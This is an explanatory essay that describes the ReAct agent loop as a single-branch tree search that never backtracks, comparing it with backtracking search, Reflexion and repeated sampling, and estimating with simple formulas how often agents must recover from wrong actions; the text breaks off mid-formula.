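# ReAct as a tree search that never backtracks, and when language-model agents recover from wrong actions

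## The ReAct loop and the basic vocabulary of search

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is a method for running a large language model as an agent, a program that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a search engine, a web browser or a command line. The model writes a few words of reasoning, issues an action and receives the result as text, then repeats this until it gives an answer or completes the task. Each step is added to a single text, which the model reads before it produces the next step. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and most agents still use some version of it.

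Tree search, a much older idea in computer science, keeps several unfinished solutions on hand and, when one goes badly, returns to an earlier point and tries something else. A plain ReAct run does not do this, because each step continues from the one before. *ML-Tool-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that do machine-learning tasks, calls ReAct unidirectional and warns that it can neglect alternatives and end in a locally optimal solution. Even without a search algorithm, though, an agent that has opened the wrong page can write that the page is wrong and click the back button. Whether this kind of correction makes up for the lack of tree search depends on exactly what each one restores.

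### What one step of the loop changes

Yao and colleagues start from any agent in any environment. At time t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. Everything up to that moment forms the context:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy, written π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each possible next action aₜ in the context cₜ. In ReAct, the language model is the policy, and the context is the text of the instructions, the task and all the steps so far. The model has no other memory of the run, so an early mistake can influence a later choice only if the text contains some trace of it.

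The environment offers a set of actions, A. On a shopping site these are searches and clicks. ReAct enlarges this set to  = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, meaning any text at all. When the model picks something from L, Yao and colleagues call it a thought. A thought does not touch the environment, so no observation comes back, and the only thing that changes is the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

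A thought can therefore affect the task only by making later actions more or less likely. For example, in one game from ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, the agent had to clean a knife and put it on a countertop. Without thoughts, the model picked up the knife and tried to clean it at the sink before going there. The game returned a message that nothing happened, and the model got stuck repeating the same commands. With thoughts, the model wrote after picking up the knife that it next needed to go to the sink, and it finished the task.

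In these runs, the model uses thoughts for purposes such as splitting a goal into parts, picking the useful fact out of a long page, or changing the plan after an unexpected result. On question-answering tasks, Yao and colleagues had the model write a thought before every action. In the household game and on the shopping site, where runs are longer, the model chose when to write one.

### A shopping trace

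WebShop, one of the original test environments, is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products. The agent receives a request and has to buy a matching item by typing searches and clicking buttons. The table shows an invented run on a simplified shop of this kind, where the request is for a red steel water bottle that holds one litre and costs under $30. The last column gives the page the shop displays after each step.

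| Step | Kind | Text added to the context | Page in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thought | I need a red steel bottle that holds one litre. | Home page |
| 2 | Action | search[red steel water bottle 1 litre] | Result list |
| 3 | Observation | A: Trail steel bottle, red, $18. B: Summit steel bottle, red, 1 L, $24. | Result list |
| 4 | Action | click[A] | Product A |
| 5 | Observation | Trail steel bottle. Red. Capacity 0.75 litre. $18. | Product A |
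| 6 | Thought | This bottle is too small. B has the right capacity in its title. | Product A |
| 7 | Action | click[Back to Search] | Result list |
| 8 | Observation | A: Trail steel bottle, red, $18. B: Summit steel bottle, red, 1 L, $24. | Result list |
| 9 | Action | click[B] | Product B |
| 10 | Observation | Summit steel bottle. Red. Capacity 1 litre. $24. | Product B |
| 11 | Thought | Red, steel, one litre, under $30. This matches. | Product B |
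| 12 | Action | click[Buy Now] | Order confirmation |
| 13 | Observation | Order placed. | Order confirmation |

Step 4 is the wrong action. Step 5 provides evidence of the mistake, and the thought in step 6 states it. Step 7 is a corrective action, meaning a new step that repairs or works around an earlier mistake while the run continues forward. The three thoughts (steps 1, 6 and 11) add to the text but don't change the shop page.

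The last column is the environment state, the condition of the outside system, which can return to an earlier condition while the context keeps growing. After step 8 the shop displays the same result list as after step 3, but the context has grown from three entries to eight, including the click on the wrong bottle and the thought about its size. Going back on the site also takes a step. The WebShop prompt in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) allows three actions, searching, clicking and thinking, and requires the agent to click Back to Search before it searches again.

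Unlike the other steps, step 12 is an irreversible action, because this shop has no button to undo a purchase. If the agent had bought bottle A at step 6, no later thought could have repaired the run.

(One detail of the real WebShop prompts departs from the formal definition. The environment answers every thought with "OK." The reply is always the same and carries no information, so the difference is one of format.)

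### The results of 2022

The first experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues prompted it with one to six worked examples, without training it for the task. Each example was a run that a person had written out with thoughts, actions and observations, and the model continued in the same pattern.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct gave the exact answer 27.4% of the time. This was slightly worse than reasoning alone, with no access to Wikipedia, which scored 29.4%. Acting alone scored 25.7%. The search tool was weak by design (it returned the first five sentences of a page, and only for an exact title), and when Yao and colleagues labelled failed runs by hand, they found some in which the model kept repeating itself. The best score, 35.1%, came from a system that ran ReAct first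 and, if it had no answer after seven steps, took a majority vote among 21 samples of pure reasoning. This fallback is a small departure from following a single path, since it abandons the stuck run and starts again.

The ReAct loop did much better on tasks that required acting. On ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues ran six trials with different worked examples. The best ReAct trial solved 71% of the games and the worst solved 48%, while the best trial of acting alone solved 45%. On WebShop, ReAct bought a fully matching product 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for acting alone and 59.6% for human experts. The experts also looked at many more products and reworded their searches more often than the model did. This suggests that the agents fell short partly because they explored fewer alternatives, though the comparison does not isolate that cause.

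When prompted, the smaller PaLM models did worse on HotpotQA with ReAct than with any of the three other methods. After Yao and colleagues trained them on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, ReAct became the best of the four methods.

### How agents run the loop now

Developers now train tool use into the model, and prompts mostly no longer include worked examples. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes two typical training stages for a 35-billion-parameter agent. Supervised fine-tuning on example calls teaches the model to write valid tool calls. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, then teaches it when to call a tool, how to recover from a tool error and when the task is complete. The second stage is needed because a wrong early call may be discovered only many turns later, and correct formatting doesn't help with that.

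Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DLLM-Searcher*, train a search agent in a comparable way. A stronger model produces example runs, a filter keeps those with correct answers and valid calls, and the trained model learns only from the thoughts and tool calls in them, since the rest is text from the search engine. They write the loop as a history H that starts with the instructions and the question and grows by one triple per round:

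Hₙ = (Hₙ₋₁, Tₙ, Aₙ, Oₙ)

Here T is the thought, A the action and O the observation. This notation puts the thought and action in one round, whereas Yao and colleagues count them as separate steps. The text that accumulates is the same.

A trained model usually signals an action with a special marker that opens a tool call. The surrounding program detects the marker, runs the tool and pastes in the result. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, examined the parts of the prompt that surrounds a user's request to the open model Qwen3-8B. When the only surrounding text was the template for formatting a tool call, with no example run, the probability that the model opened a call on a coding task was close to one.

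Some researchers keep the name ReAct for the older set-up. *Turbo Harness* (2026) uses "ReAct" for a tool-calling loop with added demonstrations and an explicit instruction to write a thought, and calls the plain loop "Default". The argument about search applies to both because both append each step to one text.

The plain loop is still a standard design in 2026. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and finds a variation of ReAct in all of them. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, fits in about 100 lines. It sends the list of messages to the model, adds the reply to the list, runs the commands in the reply, adds their output, and repeats. In spring 2026 it scored at least 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, close to the 77.6% scored by the far more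 elaborate OpenHands. The two systems used different models, so the scores are weak evidence about which loop is better, but they do show that a simple linear loop can solve most of the tasks.

Other fields use the ReAct loop too. *TreeSeeker* (2026) calls the sequential loop of reasoning, acting and observing a dominant paradigm for agents that do long web research, and *VReAct* (2026) calls ReAct the prevailing agent design in general. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the loop of coding agents to physical agents, with exactly one tool call per turn because the results of physical actions are hard to predict. In November, *IdeaTaste* (2026) used a ReAct loop with a budget of 20 model calls to produce research proposals.

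Commercial systems also have a practical reason to append. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that in OpenAI's coding agent each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one, so the server can reuse its earlier computation. When a user changes a setting in mid-conversation, Codex where possible adds a message about the change and leaves the earlier text alone. (An earlier point in a run is an exact prefix as well, so caching alone does not explain why the loop only moves forward.)

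There are two exceptions to pure appending. First, when the text nears the limit of what the model can read, Codex and Claude Code replace the older part with a summary. This shortens the history without reopening any earlier choice, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Second, some systems store branching histories. OpenHands keeps its conversations as a tree, and Anthropic lets developers fork a session to try a different approach. However, the model in OpenHands reads only the active branch at each call.

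### Trees and search algorithms

A tree is a set of nodes that branch out from a single starting node, the root. Each node may have children one step further on, and a node without children is a leaf. The useful tree for an agent is the history tree, in which each node is a whole history. The root is the context containing only the task, each edge is a possible next step, and each path down from the root is a possible run. In the shopping trace, the node after step 3 has at least two children, one for the click on A and one for the click on B.

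The branching factor is the number of alternative next steps that a search tries from one node. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a simple case in which every node has either k children or none, the goal is at one leaf, and the agent starts at the root without knowing the layout. If all the leaves are at the same depth d, there are kᵈ of them, so three options per step give 243 possible endings after five steps. When actions can include language, the number of possible next steps has no practical limit, so a search over agent runs can try only a few samples from the model at each node.

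The frontier is the set of nodes from which the search may still continue. If a search program had kept every node of the shopping run up to step 5, its frontier would contain the page of bottle A, the result list (with B not yet clicked), and the home page, where it could enter a different query. Backtracking means resuming from an earlier node and dropping the later steps from the path. *Visual Attention Reasoning via Hierarchical Search and Self-Verification* (2025) defines it as a map that sends a dead end to one of its ancestors, the nodes on the path that led there.

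A value function gives each node a score for how promising it is, and a search uses the scores to decide where to go next. The score may come from a trained model, from a language model with a prompt that asks for a rating, or from the outcomes of earlier attempts. In *VisInteract* (2026), where an agent builds charts, each node stores an action, its parameters and its observation, along with a count of visits and a running total of reward. *ML-Tool-Bench* gives the rule that turns such outcomes into an average. If V is the value of a node, N the number of visits including the latest one, and r the latest reward, then

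V ← (V × (N − 1) + r) / N

If a node's average reward is 0.4 after three visits and the fourth visit gives a reward of 1, its new average is (0.4 × 3 + 1) / 4 = 0.55.

The common search algorithms differ mainly in which frontier node they pick next:

- Depth-first search follows one path to its end and then backtracks to the nearest earlier node that still has an untried child.
- Breadth-first search tries all the nodes at one depth before it goes any deeper.
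- Best-first search always continues from the frontier node with the highest value, wherever in the tree that node lies.
- Monte Carlo tree search goes down the tree again and again, favouring nodes that have scored well or had few visits, plays on from a new node to an outcome, and updates the values along the path with the result.

Researchers have applied most of these to language models. *TreeFlex* (2026) lists Tree of Thoughts, which uses depth-first and breadth-first search to branch over pieces of reasoning, and Language Agent Tree Search, which uses Monte Carlo tree search. It also describes SWE-Search, which runs Monte Carlo tree search over versions of a software project, with a prompted language model as the value function. SWE-Search keeps the versions in a tree of saved commits, whereas *TreeFlex* describes ReAct agents as keeping a single linear history.

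## The formal argument that ReAct is a search with one branch

Any of these search algorithms turns into the ReAct loop if one deletes enough of it. To show this exactly, one needs a definition of a node. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, give one for their method, LATS:

s = [x, a₁…ᵢ, o₁…ᵢ]

Here x is the task, and a₁…ᵢ and o₁…ᵢ are the actions and observations so far. As in ReAct, the actions include thoughts, which produce no observation. A node therefore holds the same text that a ReAct agent reads at that point in its run.

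### Deleting lines from a search program

The program below is a generic search over such nodes.

```
SEARCH(task x, branching factor b, budget)
 1  frontier ← { [x] }
 2  while the frontier is not empty and the budget lasts:
 3      take a node s from the frontier
 4      sample b next steps from the model, given s
 5      for each sampled step a:
 6          put the environment in the state it had at s
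 7          execute a and receive an observation o
 8          s' ← s followed by a and o
 9          score s'
10          if s' is a successful run, return s'
11          if s' is unfinished, add s' to the frontier
12  return the best node found
```

Depth-first, breadth-first and best-first search differ only in line 3, the rule for taking a node. (Monte Carlo tree search also revisits nodes it has already expanded, so it needs a slightly longer program.)

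The frontier starts with one node. When b = 1, each pass through the loop removes that node and adds at most one, so line 3 never has more than one node to choose from. Line 6 changes nothing, because the environment is still in the state the last action left it in. Line 9 produces a score, but there is no other score to compare it with.

The test for success in line 10 can go too. If the run finishes with a wrong answer, line 11 adds nothing, the frontier is empty and the loop ends, just as it would after a right answer. This is what remains:

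```
REACT(task x, budget)
 1  s ← [x]
 2  while s is unfinished and the budget lasts:
 3      sample one next step a from the model, given s
 4      execute a and receive an observation o
 5      s ← s followed by a and o
 6  return s
```

Line 5 is the update that Zhao and colleagues use to define a search agent's history, written for single steps instead of whole rounds.

Researchers who build search methods have noticed this before. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes ordinary prompting and chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons step by step without tools, as trees of limited depth and breadth. *ToolLLM* (2023), a project that trained models to call thousands of web services, describes ReAct itself as a degraded version of the project's depth-first method.

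Setting b = 1 is stricter than keeping a single path, because a search can sample several next steps and keep only one. In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. The Tree of Thoughts program had GPT-4 propose several next steps, rate them, and keep the best few. When it kept only one partial solution at each step, it solved 45% of 100 hard games, and keeping five raised the score to 74%. Chain-of-thought, which follows a single path without comparing alternatives, solved 4%. A ReAct program also makes no such comparisons, since it never samples a second candidate.

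To match ReAct, the search must also stop after one run. LATS with a branching factor of one is not ReAct, because it makes many attempts and carries scores and written notes from one to the next. With GPT-3.5 on 100 HotpotQA questions, this version of LATS answered 48% correctly with 50 attempts per question, while ReAct reached 42% when taking the best of 250 separate runs per question. In this test the environment revealed whether each answer was right. LATS did modestly better with fewer attempts, probably because each attempt could use what it had recorded from earlier ones.

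### What the label "depth-first" adds

Descriptions of single-path agents differ on which search the agents perform. *ToolLLM* starts from depth-first search. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, interpret chain-of-thought as greedy best-first search, guided by an unknown heuristic that the model learned in training. ReAct could also be called a breadth-first search with one node at each depth. These descriptions are all correct, and ReAct is a degenerate case of each search, because every selection rule makes the same choice when the frontier holds a single node.

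The best-first reading is the least informative of them because no run could be evidence against it. Whatever step the model takes, one can say that the hidden heuristic rated it highest. Tree of Thoughts separates the heuristic from the model's choice of each step, making it a rating that a researcher can inspect and replace.

The term "depth-first" has some justification. Textbook depth-first search creates all the children of a node, ranks them and follows the best. *ToolLLM* skips the ranking, on the grounds that the child generated first was usually the best. Its program creates one child, follows it immediately, and creates another only after the model calls a function named "Finish by Giving Up". Until the model first gives up, the run is identical to a ReAct run, however many children the program allows. A breadth-first search with five branches differs from the start, since it tries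 five first steps before any second step.

The label "depth-first search" describes ReAct's path well until something goes wrong. After a mistake it is misleading, because a depth-first search would backtrack and the ReAct program has no instruction for that. Most of the data needed to backtrack is available, since every earlier node is a prefix of the current context and a program could cut the text there at any time.

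### Three ways of going back

In descriptions of agents, "going back" can refer to three different operations:

- **Cutting the context back.** The program removes the latest steps from the text, so the model reads an earlier node.
- **Restoring the environment state.** The program returns the outside system to an earlier condition, for example by loading a saved copy.
- **Taking a corrective action.** The model issues a new step, such as the click on Back to Search in the shopping trace. The context grows, and the environment changes only as far as that action changes it.

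To backtrack fully, an agent that acts on the world has to both shorten its context and restore its environment. If it does only one, the two no longer match. Suppose a program cut the shopping trace back to step 3 but left the shop unchanged. The context would end with the result list, while the shop still displayed bottle A. The model would probably click on B, but bottle A's page has no such button. If the program restored the shop but kept the full context, the latest observation would describe a page that is no longer open.

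A corrective action may fail to restore even the environment. The best-first search for web agents in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) backtracks by resetting the site and repeating the actions that led to the chosen node. It does not use the browser's back button, because going back can lose the scroll position and any text typed into the page. In *TreeFlex*, the agent itself picks the node to resume, and each node stores the context state and the environment state separately so that the program can restore each by its own method.

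### The shopping trace, drawn twice

The first drawing shows the run from the previous section as a history tree. The numbers are the steps of the trace, and the dotted branch is the option the agent passed over at step 4.

```
task
└─ 1      thought: I need a red steel bottle, 1 litre
   └─ 2-3    search → result list
      ├─ 4-5    click[A] → product A
      │  └─ 6      thought: too small
      │     └─ 7-8    click[Back to Search] → result list
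      │        └─ 9-10   click[B] → product B
      │           └─ 11     thought: this matches
      │              └─ 12-13  click[Buy Now] → order placed
      └╌ click[B] → product B   (never tried from here)
```

The path only goes deeper. The agent eventually clicks on B, but from a node three levels below the one where it made the mistake. A backtracking search would have taken the dotted branch instead.

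The second drawing shows the same run as a graph of environment states, in which each page of the shop appears once.

```
Home page --search--> Result list --click[A]--> Product A
                        |    ^                      |
                        |    +----Back to Search----+
                        |
                        +--click[B]--> Product B --Buy Now--> Order confirmation
```

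This graph contains a loop. The agent goes from the result list to bottle A, returns to the list and leaves by another route, which most people would call backtracking.

A history tree can't contain such a loop. Every step makes the history longer, so no history can equal an earlier one. ReAct therefore never backtracks, by construction, even in runs where the agent recovers from a wrong action. This is a fact about the program, and it doesn't by itself imply that agents recover badly.

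Some criticisms of ReAct don't keep the two drawings separate. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *RE-TRAC* that the linear design makes it difficult to revisit earlier states. If those states are nodes of the history tree, revisiting them is impossible. If they are web pages, the difficulty depends on the site. A research agent can usually reopen a page in one step, and going back also takes one step in the simplified shop here. On the real WebShop site, the "Back to search" button leads to the empty search page, so an agent that wants its result list back also has to repeat the query.

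The second visit to the result list is also a new node, because the model has since read about bottle A and may well choose differently.

### Why old text is enough for reasoning but not for acting

When a model only reasons, restoring the earlier text returns it to its earlier state, because its next step depends on what it reads and no outside system has changed. Zhou and colleagues give this as the key motivation for LATS. Monte Carlo tree search normally needs a way to undo steps in its environment, but for many language tasks a program can paste the earlier text back in.

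The model chooses step a from the text s alone, with probability π(a | s), but when that step is an action, the observation depends on the environment state e as well as on a. Pasting old text back restores s but leaves e unchanged. How much this matters depends on what the actions do.

Restoring the environment hardly matters if the agent's actions only read from it. A Wikipedia search doesn't change Wikipedia, so the stored observations remain valid. The saved environment state in *TreeFlex* is therefore empty for research questions, whereas for programming tasks it is a snapshot of the code.

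If a program can reset whatever the actions change, backtracking is possible but takes extra work. In the simulated websites that Koh and colleagues used, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so the sequence of actions determines the state. Their program can reach a node at depth i by resetting the site and replaying i actions. To limit these slow replays, the program adds each new page to the frontier under its parent's score and scores the page itself only when its turn comes. Scoring each page as soon as the agent opened it would require more returning and replaying. On a live site, where prices and stock change, a replay might not lead to the same page.

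Data-science agents face a similar problem with objects in memory. In *ML-Tool-Bench*, the state consists of the messages, data tables and trained models. If the agent keeps altering a single table, one bad call can corrupt it and force the run to start again, even though the text of every earlier step survives. The benchmark therefore lets agents save each tool's output under a name they choose, so a search can branch from an earlier version.

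Restoring earlier text or replaying actions doesn't help when an action is irreversible. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LATS needs environments that can return to earlier states, and list programming, WebShop, ALFWorld and tool use through web services as examples. Koh and colleagues suggest using a classifier to block irreversible actions during the search, or a model to predict their results.

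Following a single path can be safer when actions have real effects. A ReAct agent executes only the steps it has chosen, whereas a search with five branches executes five steps from each node it expands, and on a product page one of them may be "Buy Now". Best-of-k sampling is no safer, because it compares runs only after they have all finished. On a live shop, ten runs could place ten orders.

### A thought can contain a comparison

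The branching factor counts only the steps that the program samples and executes, not the options that the model considers while writing a thought. *WebCoT* (2025) uses this difference to train web agents. A slower system samples several possible actions, simulates where each would lead, scores the results and picks one. The training data describe this whole procedure as a single paragraph of reasoning, and the agent learns to write such paragraphs. *WebCoT* takes this approach partly because tree search on real websites is resource-intensive and risks irreversible actions. The trained agent still follows one path through the history tree, but it may do a small search within its reasoning at each node.

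For problems that need only reasoning, this weakens the argument considerably. A model playing the Game of 24 can write that 4 + 9 cannot lead to 24 and return to the original four numbers, all within one thought. Although it only adds text, it does roughly what a depth-first search does when it backtracks.

For actions, the comparison relies on predicted results. In step 6 of the shopping trace, the agent chooses B in its thought because the result list showed B's capacity. Had the list omitted capacities, the agent would have had to open both pages to tell the bottles apart. Koh and colleagues make the same argument for search, which executes each candidate and evaluates the actual result. Whether one branch is a serious limit therefore depends partly on how well the model can predict the results of its actions.

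### What happens to failures

A ReAct agent never removes anything from its path, so at step 9 of the trace the model can still read that A was too small. A program that had cut the text back to step 3 would have deleted this fact along with the wrong click. The model would then have the same text that led it to click on A the first time, and if the probability of that click was 0.8, it would be 0.8 again.

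Search methods therefore tend to give the model some record of what failed. *ToolLLM* includes the earlier attempts from the same node in the prompt and asks for a different one. When there were few possible steps, Yao, Yu and colleagues had the Tree of Thoughts model propose its candidates one after another in the same text so that it would not repeat itself. Strictly speaking, a search that adds such a record returns to an edited copy of the earlier node, because the text has changed.

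Keeping every failure in the context also has drawbacks. *TreeFlex* argues that old attempts use up the limited context and obscure the relevant evidence, and *TreeSeeker* warns that a single-path agent may continue to build on weak evidence. In the original experiments, ReAct runs sometimes got stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions even though these were still in the context.

### Starting over, with and without a memory

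The simplest way to give ReAct a second chance is to restart from the root. Best-of-k sampling runs ReAct k times and keeps the best run. In theory this is nearly as powerful as tree search. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that tree search doesn't make a model fundamentally more capable than parallel sampling does, but can make it much more efficient, and cites a nearly fourfold gain in efficiency on the Game of 24.

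Suppose a task takes five steps and the model gets each one right half of the time. A whole run then succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so a success takes 32 full runs on average, or 160 steps. A search that could recognise a wrong step at once and retry from the same node would need about two tries per step, or ten steps in total. This assumes that the check is perfect and that returning to the node takes no extra work, and neither is true of real searches.

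*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) also starts over after a failed attempt, but gives the agent written feedback on its earlier attempts. An agent, often a ReAct agent, makes a complete attempt at a task, and an evaluator scores it. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the whole run and the score, then writes a short text about what went wrong and what to do instead. The program stores this reflection, resets the environment and starts the agent again with the stored text in its context. To save space, it usually keeps only one to three reflections.

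Shinn and colleagues tested this on 134 ALFWorld household games. The program ended an attempt when the agent repeated the same action with the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. A plain ReAct agent could also restart, but without reflections. ReAct with reflections solved 130 games over 12 rounds, while plain ReAct stopped improving after six or seven. Because both agents could restart, the difference comes from the written memory. In a common error in the failed runs, the agent believed it was holding an object it had never picked up, then took many more steps on that assumption. Reflection removed almost all of these cases.

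On HotpotQA, plain retries solved none of the questions the agent had failed in the first round, but retries with reflections, which are short diagnoses of the failed attempt, solved some. Shinn and colleagues also tried giving the agent the transcript of its last attempt without a reflection. Adding the reflection improved results by a further 8 percentage points. These agents also received feedback from the environment on whether each answer was right, which a user's request normally doesn't provide.

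Reflection has helped less elsewhere. In tests by Zhou and colleagues with GPT-3.5, Reflexion scored 51% on HotpotQA, against 38% for the best of several plain ReAct runs. On WebShop, Reflexion scored 35% against 32%, and they found that its reflections were often too generic to be useful. It seems easier to write a helpful note about a wrong fact than about buying a slightly wrong product.

All these models are old, but researchers still use the idea. In the 2026 system by Zhu and colleagues, the agent writes a structured summary of its evidence, open uncertainties, failures and plans after each research run, and the next run starts from that summary. The number of tool calls fell from one run to the next, which suggests that later runs did not just repeat earlier ones.

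The table compares these methods with those that return to points in the middle of a run. "Return point" means the node from which a method continues after a failure, and the last column covers only what the model can read when it chooses its next action.

| Method | Branching factor | Return point | Scoring | Memory of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | None | None | All earlier steps of the run |
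| Best-of-k sampling | 1 in each run, k runs from the root | Root | Finished runs only | None |
| Reflexion | 1 in each attempt | Root, after a reset | Each finished or interrupted attempt | Usually one to three written reflections |
| Depth-first search with retries, as in *ToolLLM* | 1 at first, more after the model gives up | An earlier node on the path | None, the model decides when to give up | Earlier attempts from the same node |
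| Best-first search, as in Koh and colleagues | Up to 5 | Highest-scoring node in the frontier | Language model rates each page it takes from the frontier | None from other branches |
| LATS | Usually 5 | Any promising node, chosen from the root down | Language-model rating, agreement among samples, and final outcomes | Reflections on failed runs |
| Agent-directed search, as in *TreeFlex* | Chosen by the agent | Any saved node | No numerical score, the agent compares summaries | Summaries of all branches when it picks a node, only the current path when it acts |

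## What the argument predicts about recovery

A ReAct agent has to repair its mistakes while moving forward, because its program never returns to an earlier node. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how often these repairs must succeed and what restarts or backtracking could add.

### How quickly small errors add up

Suppose that a task takes n steps, that each step fails with probability e whatever happened before, and that the agent never repairs a failure. The run then succeeds only if every step does:

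P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.05 and n = 20, this is about 0.36, so an agent that gets 95% of its steps right would fail almost two thirds of its 20-step runs.

If the agent repairs a share q of its failures, a step ruins the run with probability e(1 − q) instead of e:

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − q))ⁿ

With q = 0.5, the success rate rises to about 0.60. The table gives more values, all for e = 0.05.

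| Share of failures repaired (q) | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Repairing half of the failures has the same effect as halving the error rate, and it roughly doubles the length of task that the agent can complete at a given success rate. (The formula is slightly generous because it treats repairs as free. If each repair takes three extra steps that can also go wrong, 0.60 becomes about 0.58.)

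In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied similar reasoning to data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, defined as the time a person needs to do them. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

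I don't think the fit supports that inference, because e and q enter the formula only through the product e(1 − q). An agent that fails 5% of its steps and repairs half of the failures has the same curve as one that fails 2.5% and repairs none. Measuring recovery therefore requires examining the steps within the runs.

The assumption of a constant error rate is also doubtful. Ord concluded in 2026 that failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot establish this either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. In Zhao's experiments, two open models made more errors on the same opening steps when the task had twice as many steps, mainly because the prompt then contained longer lists, so e can depend on n.

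Errors may also cluster within a run. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) expect success to fall faster than the independent-step model predicts, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks and found that the effect of task length depended heavily on the type of work. The average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing.

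The chance of repair varies between tasks too. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that success declined geometrically with the number of steps, and that every model declined most steeply on a cipher task. In that task, misapplying one early edit makes every later step wrong, however well the model reasons afterwards, so q is close to 0.

### Four conditions for a repair

An agent repairs a failure only if all of the following hold:

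1. An observation reveals the mistake.
2. The agent can undo the effect or work around it.
3. The model then picks a different step.
4. Enough budget and context remain to finish the task.

The share q is the product of the four probabilities, each calculated assuming the earlier conditions hold. If each is 0.85, q is 0.85⁴, or about 0.52. An agent can therefore be fairly good at every part of recovery and still fail in almost half of the runs in which it makes a mistake.

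The shopping trace met all four conditions. Each row of the table changes one detail of the trace so that a different condition fails. As before, the request is for a one-litre bottle, and bottle A holds 0.75 litres.

| What fails | What happens | Would backtracking help? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A's page doesn't list a capacity, and the agent buys A. | Only if the search also opens B, or if the scorer marks A down for the missing information. |
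| Undoing | The agent buys A and then reads "0.75 litre" in the order confirmation. | Not on a live shop. On a test site, the program can reset the shop. |
| Choosing differently | The agent goes back to the result list and clicks on A again. | Only if the program rules out A or keeps a record that it failed. |
| Finishing | The agent may take four actions. It searches, opens A, goes back and opens B, and the run ends one click short of the purchase. | Only if the abandoned branch doesn't count towards the limit. |

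Backtracking by itself mainly helps an agent undo its actions, because it can fully restore a page or file that a corrective action would restore only partly. It doesn't help the agent notice mistakes, since a search program also needs some signal that a node is bad. If agents fail mostly because they overlook their mistakes, adding a search algorithm should help little unless it also brings new information, either from a scorer or from trying the alternatives. If they notice mistakes but cannot undo the damage, restoring an earlier state should help a lot.

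Delay makes most of these conditions harder to meet. By the time an agent notices an old mistake, it may have taken an irreversible action, used up more of its budget and built more steps on the mistake. Early detection should therefore matter more than it does in the formula, which uses the same chance of repair for every failure.

### What restarts could add

Best-of-k sampling avoids the need for repair by starting again from the root. If each run succeeds with probability p, the runs are independent, and a perfect judge picks a successful run whenever there is one, then

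P(at least one success in k runs) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Five independent runs that each succeed with probability 0.36 have about a 0.89 chance of at least one success. To match this in a single run of 20 steps, a ReAct agent would have to recover from nearly nine out of ten wrong actions, though it would use about a fifth as many steps.

The runs are not independent if they share a cause of failure, such as a misleading task description or a fact the model doesn't know. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that shared conditions can only lower the chance of at least one success, for a given average p. Suppose the agent succeeds at a rate of 0.68 on half of the tasks and 0.04 on the other half. The average is still 0.36, but the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is now only 0.59. The later runs are mostly unnecessary on the easier half and mostly fail on the harder half.

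One can measure this dependence by counting how often all k runs succeed. If runs were independent, this would happen with probability pᵏ, where p is the success rate of a single run. A higher figure means that successes cluster on certain tasks. Khanal and colleagues cite a test on retail tasks in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts. Eight independent attempts would all succeed about 2% of the time, but all eight succeeded 25% of the time. Zhao cites a similar finding for METR's data, where every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected under independence.

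The size of the shortfall follows from how much tasks differ in difficulty. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80% of the problems. They describe the spread of success rates across problems with two numbers, α and β, which give

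P(at least one success in k runs) = 1 − (β/(α + β)) × ((β + 1)/(α + β + 1)) × … × ((β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1))

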